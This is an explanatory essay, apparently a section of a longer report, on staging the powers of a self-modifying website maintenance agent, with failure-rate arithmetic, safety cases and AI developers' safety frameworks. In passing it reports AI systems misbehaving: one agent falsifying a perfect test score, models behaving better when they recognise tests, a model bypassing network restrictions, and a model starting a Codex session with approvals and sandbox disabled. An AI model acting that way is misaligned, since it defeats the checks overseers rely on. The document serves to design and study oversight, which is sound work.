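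These scores are weak evidence of practical skill, because researchers now consider SWE-bench Verified flawed. Its tasks come from public repositories, so a newer model may have seen the solutions in training, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their own results. Self-modifying agents can also find the answers while they work, as Roesner and Kohno found in the version histories of programming tasks. Wang and colleagues were concerned about contamination, so they tested Huxley's agent on a more recent set, SWE-Bench-Live Lite, where it solved 27.0% of the tasks and the previous leader solved 24.7%.

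### Improving an agent before release

All the gains in the table came from sandboxes. No customer depended on the agents while they changed, so a developer could get similar gains offline and ship the best version as fixed code.

Liu and colleagues tested how well such a frozen version works with other models. They let an agent running Qwen3.6 improve its own harness, froze the harness, and replaced only the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45% on the 60 tasks with the starting harness and 75% with the improved one. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 50% to 66.7%. The DeepSeek agents gained more than the Qwen agent had, although neither had rewritten anything.

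They also tested frozen harnesses on a different kind of task. The agents had improved themselves on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, and then attempted SWE-bench Pro, which requires work on larger projects. Mendel's agent solved 26.7% of these tasks, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent. Huxley's solved only 13.3%, less than the starting agent, even though it had become much better at Polyglot. Before adopting a harness that was improved on other tasks, a developer should test it on her own.

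The tennis club's developer can benefit from this without eight expensive GPUs, because a company that makes coding agents can do the work once and sell the result to thousands of customers. The improved harness would arrive like any other software update, with a version number and a release date. The company's tests would apply to the code she was running, and she could go back to the previous release if the new one did badly.

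An agent improved offline and then frozen can still be unsafe. A version chosen for its programming score may have lost safeguards that nobody measured, so the developer still has to test for that. Freezing the agent makes this easier because she has only one version to test, and it doesn't change afterward.

The SelfSearch researchers also froze their agent before testing it on several benchmarks, as the Ouroboros developers did for their benchmark runs. Even researchers enthusiastic about self-modification seem to prefer a fixed agent when they evaluate it.

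### Whether several agents do better than one

How much developers lose by postponing persistent child agents depends first on whether child agents help at all. In 2025 Anthropic and Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gave developers opposite advice. Anthropic reported that a lead agent with subagents did much better on its research questions than a single agent, though together they used many more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Cognition advised against building such systems, because agents that can't see all of one another's work make conflicting decisions.

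They may both be right about the work they had in mind. Reading the release notes of twenty packages can be split into twenty jobs, and a mistake in one won't affect the others. Changing the booking form and the database behind it is harder to divide. If one child agent stores times in London time and another assumes UTC, each half will work by itself, but the website will show the wrong times during British Summer Time.

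A group of agents can also appear better merely because it does more work. Suppose that one attempt at a repair succeeds 40% of the time, that attempts are independent, and that a reliable test can pick out a correct repair. Three children working in parallel will find one with probability

1 − 0.6³ = 0.784

A single agent that makes three separate attempts will succeed just as often as three child agents that make one attempt each. The children would finish sooner, but comparing them with one attempt by one agent would make the benefit of extra attempts look like a benefit of teamwork. A fair comparison has to give both arrangements the same total amount of computing.

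Delegation didn't help in one SICA experiment. The main agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could pass problems to a subagent running o3-mini, a model trained for reasoning. On two sets of hard maths and science questions, o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79%, an average of 83%, while the whole system averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues saw that the main agent often just handed over the problem, and they suspect that the surrounding agent system interrupted o3-mini's reasoning.

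They had better reasons for using subagents in long programming jobs. One round of self-improvement could take about an hour, and subagents kept the details out of the main agent's context.

This benefit comes from temporary child agents. The developer could let the maintenance agent use them and still postpone any child that outlives its task. She would lose a narrower set of uses, mainly tasks that have to continue between sessions or that depend on remembering one person over months, as with Cloudflare's long-lived assistants.

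### Gains that only a running agent can provide

Some improvements depend on conditions that the developer can't reproduce before release. The club might connect its website to an unusual payment service, or its members might phrase requests in ways that no benchmark includes. The agent will encounter these problems only after release, and the developer may never see them.

Even then, the agent can leave its repair for the developer to install, so what she gives up is time. Suppose that a fault wastes 20 minutes a day, that she gets round to the repair after three days, and that checking it takes her 15 minutes. If the agent had installed the repair at once, she would have saved 75 minutes. But if a bad repair would waste ten hours, and her check would have caught it, immediate installation is worthwhile only if fewer than one repair in eight is bad:

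75 / 600 = 12.5%

Waiting does little harm at the club, where the developer is nearby and the faults are few. But if a company runs agents for 5,000 clubs, each club may have its own faults, and nobody can check 5,000 sets of repairs by hand. The company could group similar repairs and ship a few of them to everyone, but unusual local repairs would wait a long time or never be made, so most of the harm from the postponement would fall on its customers.

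An agent could recover part of this loss by keeping notes, which need no change to its code. For example, it could record that the payment service rejects amounts without two decimal places, and follow that note afterwards. But notes are also a form of self-modification, and the experiments on memory showed that they can do harm too, so the company would have to decide whether the postponement covers them.

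Liu and colleagues, whose agent reached the highest score in the table, ran it in isolated containers without network access. They advise a new safety review before connecting an agent with these powers to production systems or outside services.

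## What to verify before adding each capability

Liu and colleagues advise a safety review, but the tennis club's developer still has to decide what it should check. One approach is to add the maintenance agent's powers in stages, with checks to pass before each one. No source proposes the whole order below, which combines the arguments for postponement, the failures that experimenters found, and the controls that builders already use.

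### Six stages for the maintenance agent

The gates apply only to the live website. The developer can try any stage sooner on a copy of the site with invented members, and much of her evidence will have to come from that copy.

| Capability | Gate | Evidence that meets it | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed loop without child agents | The agent does its job, keeps to its permissions and stops when told to | 300 clean runs on the copy, with stop commands at random moments | A missed stop or forbidden action takes it off the live site |
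| Temporary child agents, one level deep | One stop command and one spending limit cover the parent and all its children | Stop drills while several children are busy | A child outlives its task or has permissions its parent lacks |
| Changes that the agent proposes and the developer installs | She can read every proposal first, and can restore code and memory together | She catches bad proposals that a colleague planted, and a practice restore brings back the old behaviour | Unread proposals pile up, or a harmful one gets past her |
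| Reviewed changes to prompts and skills, without her approval each time | An automatic reviewer catches harmful changes, and the agent can't alter the reviewer or the tests | The reviewer catches planted changes, and the whole agent passes its safety tests after each accepted one | Safety results fall below those of the fixed loop |
| Persistent child agents | Each has a named owner, an expiry date and a stop command that works without its parent | Stop drills after the parent has ended and after a restart | A child is missing from the list or runs past its expiry date |
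| Changes to harness code | The stop command, permissions, tests and logs are in a core that the agent can't write to | A proof or exhaustive check of the core, and fresh tests of each accepted version | The core's fingerprint changes, or the log has a gap |

Memory isn't a low-risk layer, given how far refusals fell in Shao and colleagues' memory experiment. Even with a fixed loop, the developer should clear the agent's notes after every task until the agent reaches the stage of proposing changes. After that, she can treat each note as a proposal.

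Before the agent proposes anything, the builder should write down what it may change. Gertler and colleagues want every release of a harness to list the parts that may change and the parts that may not, and to state who can authorise a change and what enforces the rule. They also want a record of each important change that gives the old and new values, who asked for it, who authorised it, how long it was in force and whether anyone reversed it. They note that Claude Code doesn't produce such a record by itself, though its logs allow a partial reconstruction.

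Switching to a new model sends the agent back to the first row, whatever stage it has reached, because all the earlier results came from the old model. The tests and drills already exist, so the developer can rerun them and quickly restore the agent's powers if the results hold.

Builders disagree about the order in which to add capabilities. Razzhigaev and colleagues let Ouroboros rewrite its own harness but don't let its children do so. A child that edits files works in an isolated copy, and the parent checks which files it touched before merging the result. Children can be nested two levels deep by default, and an owner can raise the limit to 500. Hermes Agent's developers put memory and skills ahead of more elaborate delegation. Steunebrink would allow self-modification from the start but delay giving the agent power over the world. A strict supporter of KANSI would never let the first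 pivotal AI modify itself.

The dependencies between stages matter more than their exact order. A persistent child needs a stop command that works without its parent, and a self-modifying agent needs tests it can't edit. A developer with no use for child agents could skip both child-agent stages and go straight from reviewed prompts to harness code.

### What 300 clean runs can establish

Suppose the agent fails with the same probability p on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

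(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If the agent failed more than 1% of the time, it would complete 300 runs without a failure in fewer than one test series in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the developer would then need about 473 runs in total, with no further failures, to get back to 1%.

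The bound covers only the version she tested. Getting the same assurance for each of 50 accepted rewrites would take 15,000 runs. If a run took two minutes and cost 20 cents (invented figures), they would take 500 hours and cost $3,000. Testing each of Hope's 1,085 commits this way would have taken about 325,000 runs.

She can reduce the work by testing changes in batches. With ten rewrites per batch, 50 rewrites need only 1,500 runs. But no rewrite can reach the live site until its batch passes, and if the batch fails, she has to find out which change was responsible.

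The agent can also pass by trying often enough. A version that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure. If the agent proposes 50 such versions, and she tests each separately, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.049)⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

So the developer has to count the versions she rejected as well as the one she accepted. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, which proposes catching and correcting misaligned models by trial and error, warns of the same effect in training. Each time developers find a warning sign, adjust the training and test again, they select slightly for models that can get past the tests. The essay suggests that developers with a full set of excellent checks might safely repeat this thousands of times, but that with only two or three checks, a handful of repeats could be too many. A developer can protect against this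 by reserving some tests for versions she is about to release.

### Trees of agents

If the maintenance agent starts five children, and each of those starts five more, there are 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 agents. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 27%

To bring the whole tree's failure rate down to 1%, each agent would have to fail only about 0.03% of the time, and showing that would take about 9,200 runs of each kind of agent without a failure. A developer who plans to run trees should instead test the complete tree. Running it 300 times takes about as much work, 9,300 agent runs, and bounds the tree's failure rate directly, without assuming that the agents fail independently. It can also expose mistakes in how they hand work to one another.

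The agents' failures are probably not independent, because the agents usually share a model and many of their instructions. If all 31 agents failed in exactly the same situations, the chance of any failure in a run would be only 1%, but they would all fail at once. The average would be 0.31 failures per run of the tree whether or not the failures were independent. The difference matters when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes, because a parent that misreads a booking rule will probably approve the work of a child that misread it in the same way.

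Test runs can be correlated too. Suppose that the 300 runs consist of 30 situations, repeated ten times each. A standard approximation for the number of independent runs they are worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of repeats per situation and ρ is the correlation between repeats. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5%. If repeats always turn out the same, they are worth only 30, and the bound is about 10%. A perfectly clean record contains no failures from which to estimate ρ, so new situations are usually a better use of money than more repeats.

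### When an agent behaves differently under test

This arithmetic assumes that the agent meets the same conditions in the tests as on the live site. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the evaluations before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had learned, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. In the table's terms, OpenAI moved the system back a stage and later let it advance again.

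Testing is even less informative if the model recognises a test and therefore behaves better. If the maintenance agent recognises 270 of the 300 runs and always behaves well in those, only the other 30 are evidence of how it will behave on the live site, and the bound is again about 10%. If it recognises every run, the tests give no bound, however many there are.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI advises developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. It also recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade people who monitor that reasoning. More simply, the club's developer can build tests from real requests and compare how the agent behaves in them with how it behaved when those requests first arrived.

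*Putting up Bumpers* suggests a harder trial, in which researchers who know every check try to build a misaligned model that gets past all of them. If they succeed, the checks aren't good enough. If they fail, that is only indirect evidence that the checks work, because the researchers have tried just a few of the ways a model could be misaligned.

### Cheaper evidence than more runs

#### A small core that never changes

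Nobody can examine every possible response of a language model, but the supervisor program that stops it may be only a few hundred lines long. The developer might prove that the supervisor ends every process on its list, and that no process started by the agent can write to the supervisor's folder. The proof wouldn't depend on the rest of the code, so it would hold however many times that code was rewritten. It would still depend on the operating system working as documented.

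Nayebi offers a more ambitious proof, about the agent's values. For a single decision, the chance that the agent bypasses human approval, lies or takes a needlessly irreversible action is at most

C · ε

where ε combines the errors in the agent's learned values and in its planning. C is smaller when the safety goals outweigh the task by wider margins. If C is 1.5 and ε is 0.01, the bound is 1.5%, and halving the errors halves it. The difficulty is that someone has to know ε, and there is no established way to measure it for a language model.

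Nayebi also proves that obeying people and doing good are separate properties. An agent can obey every stop command and still do more harm than good if nobody gives the command in time. So with a proof that the agent obeys stop commands, the developer still needs ordinary tests to check that it books the right courts.

#### Old failures as permanent tests

The developer can turn each fault they find into a regression test, which checks that the fault hasn't returned. The agent must not be able to edit these tests or the code that reports results to them, or it could repeat agent 114's false perfect score.

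After its July pause, OpenAI similarly replayed a small set of the situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of those, the model started another session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to use a command-line tool. It ran the session with a setting that skips approvals and the sandbox, although it didn't need that setting. The harm may have been slight, but the monitor missed an agent giving its child more freedom than the task required, which is one of the things that would send the maintenance agent back a stage.

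Replays cost little and rarely go out of date, but they cover only the failures people already know about. They belong alongside new tests.

#### Staged release and expiry dates

The developer can get some evidence from real use if she limits the damage a bad version can do. She could let a new version run one court for a week while the old version runs the others. A fault would then affect only a few members instead of all of them, and she could switch that court back to the old version.

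An expiry date also limits how long a fault can last. If a child agent lives for 24 hours and goes wrong at a random moment, it can do damage for 12 hours on average. Without an expiry date, it can do damage until somebody notices. Starting a new child each day stops one child's mistakes from accumulating, provided the new child doesn't inherit the old one's notes, but it doesn't make a fault less likely.

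#### Stopping the whole tree

The most direct way to check that a stop command works is to run a drill with child agents running, some busy and some orphaned. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a system called Control Room to stop its models. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, it can stop further model output for research work within 35 seconds of a command. The control is in the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project doesn't have to build its own shutdown.

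This design suits trees of agents well because a child that is missing from its parent's list of processes still needs a model to decide what to do next, and cutting off the model stops it. The club's developer could do the same by cancelling the access key that all her agents use. This wouldn't stop a script that a child had left running, or a child that had found a key to another company's model, so a drill should include both cases.

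#### Several checks that fail for different reasons

Six independent checks that each miss 30% of faults would together miss fewer than one in a thousand (0.3⁶ ≈ 0.07%). *Putting up Bumpers* recommends roughly this many, including audits of the model's internal workings, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release. When a check finds a problem, developers look for the probable cause, go back to an earlier point in training and try again.

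Combining the six checks helps much less if they share a blind spot. If 5% of faults are invisible to all six, together they miss at least 5%, however well they catch the rest. A developer who already has three language-model reviewers would therefore probably gain more from a human reader or a conventional program than from a fourth model.

### How published conditions compare

The closest existing practice is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces it to safety-critical industries. For the maintenance agent, a safety case for persistent children would state the claim that every child stops within a minute, give the evidence from the drills, and explain why the drills resemble real use.

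OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

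Several of its guidelines resemble the gates above. The Indian Express reports that agent transcripts would go into storage that nobody can overwrite, and that a serious alert would page a person on call and pause the run automatically. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that several senior people would review each safety case and any one of them could veto the run. If a model turned out to be misaligned, the company should be able to find everything that had used its output. A developer whose parent agent proves faulty likewise needs to be able to find its children and the tools it wrote.

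The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, so they wouldn't apply when the maintenance agent rewrites its harness on the live site. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also covers deployment. It describes three stages (sandboxed research, use by employees and release to outsiders) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next. During research, OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment and the controls around it. These stages expand where a model can act, whereas the maintenance agent's stages expand what it can do to itself and what it can start. A developer needs both kinds of stages, since an agent that rewrites its code in a sandbox may be safer than one that can't rewrite its code but has the club's payment password.

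OpenAI has also published a rule for when to stop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after a concern arises. Staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule requires staff to justify continuing, as advocates of postponement would want, but an agent that acts every few seconds can do a lot in an hour. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing the monitored models use.

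OpenAI has voluntarily paused its own work. In August it held back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, and IT之家 reports an 11-day halt after a model in training bypassed its network restrictions on 20 September. A company under more commercial pressure might decide differently.

Among public rules and statements, the Beijing statement remains the most explicit on both self-improvement and copying. The EU's AI Act partly covers self-improvement. Gertler and colleagues explain that it requires makers of high-risk systems to document "pre-determined changes" and to log events automatically throughout the system's life. A list of what an agent may change would fit in that documentation. But the Act doesn't set a common way to apply these duties when a harness changes independently of its model, and an agent that books tennis courts probably isn't high-risk.

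A more recent proposal shows how a capability check can miss self-modification. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each set level of capability. At the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. OpenAI favours basing the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations.

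Perplexity measures the model, so it stays the same when an agent rewrites its harness. An agent could become much more capable this way without approaching the next level. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the measure also can't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The other evaluations would have to test the complete agent to capture such gains.

### If "verified" never arrives

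Critics of postponement can object that the conditions for adding these capabilities may never be met. No number of clean runs brings the upper bound on the failure rate to zero, no checker works for every case, and developers must repeat the verification with each new model. A developer who says "not until we have verified it" might therefore mean "never", without having to defend a ban.

A developer can set each gate at a tolerable level of risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which is a much lower standard than proof that nothing will go wrong. The developer can base her standard on how much each kind of failure matters and how often the agent acts. For example, an agent that does 20 jobs a day does 7,300 a year.

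| Failure | How many she would tolerate | Highest failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wastes ten minutes of her time | 73 a year | 1% | 300 |
| Emails every member a wrong booking | One a year | 0.014% | About 22,000 |
| Destroys the bookings for good | One a century | 0.00014% | About 2.2 million |

She will never do 2.2 million runs, but she can keep a backup that the agent can't reach. If she can restore the bookings from it in ten minutes, destroying them moves from the last row to the first. Limiting the emails the agent can send without approval would move the failure in the middle row to the first row too. Making failure less harmful is often the easiest way to meet a gate, and 300 runs may then be enough.

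This reply doesn't work for harm that nobody can undo. If a self-modifying AI could do permanent damage to the world, there would be no backup to restore, and the tolerable failure rate would be far below anything testing could establish. *Putting up Bumpers* concedes that its methods probably stop being reliable once systems are much better than people at reasoning. Supporters of postponement should acknowledge that, for such systems, it does amount to a ban until someone finds another kind of evidence.

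A gate can also be too easy to pass. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company does not deploy models with "High" capabilities until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and its leadership can accept or reject the safety group's recommendations. This avoids an impossible standard but lets the people who want to proceed decide what is sufficient. The club's developer has the same conflict of interest on a smaller scale. She would do better to write down the tolerable rate before she sees any results, have someone else at the club agree to any increase, and set a date for deciding whether to pay for more tests, redesign the agent or give up the capability.
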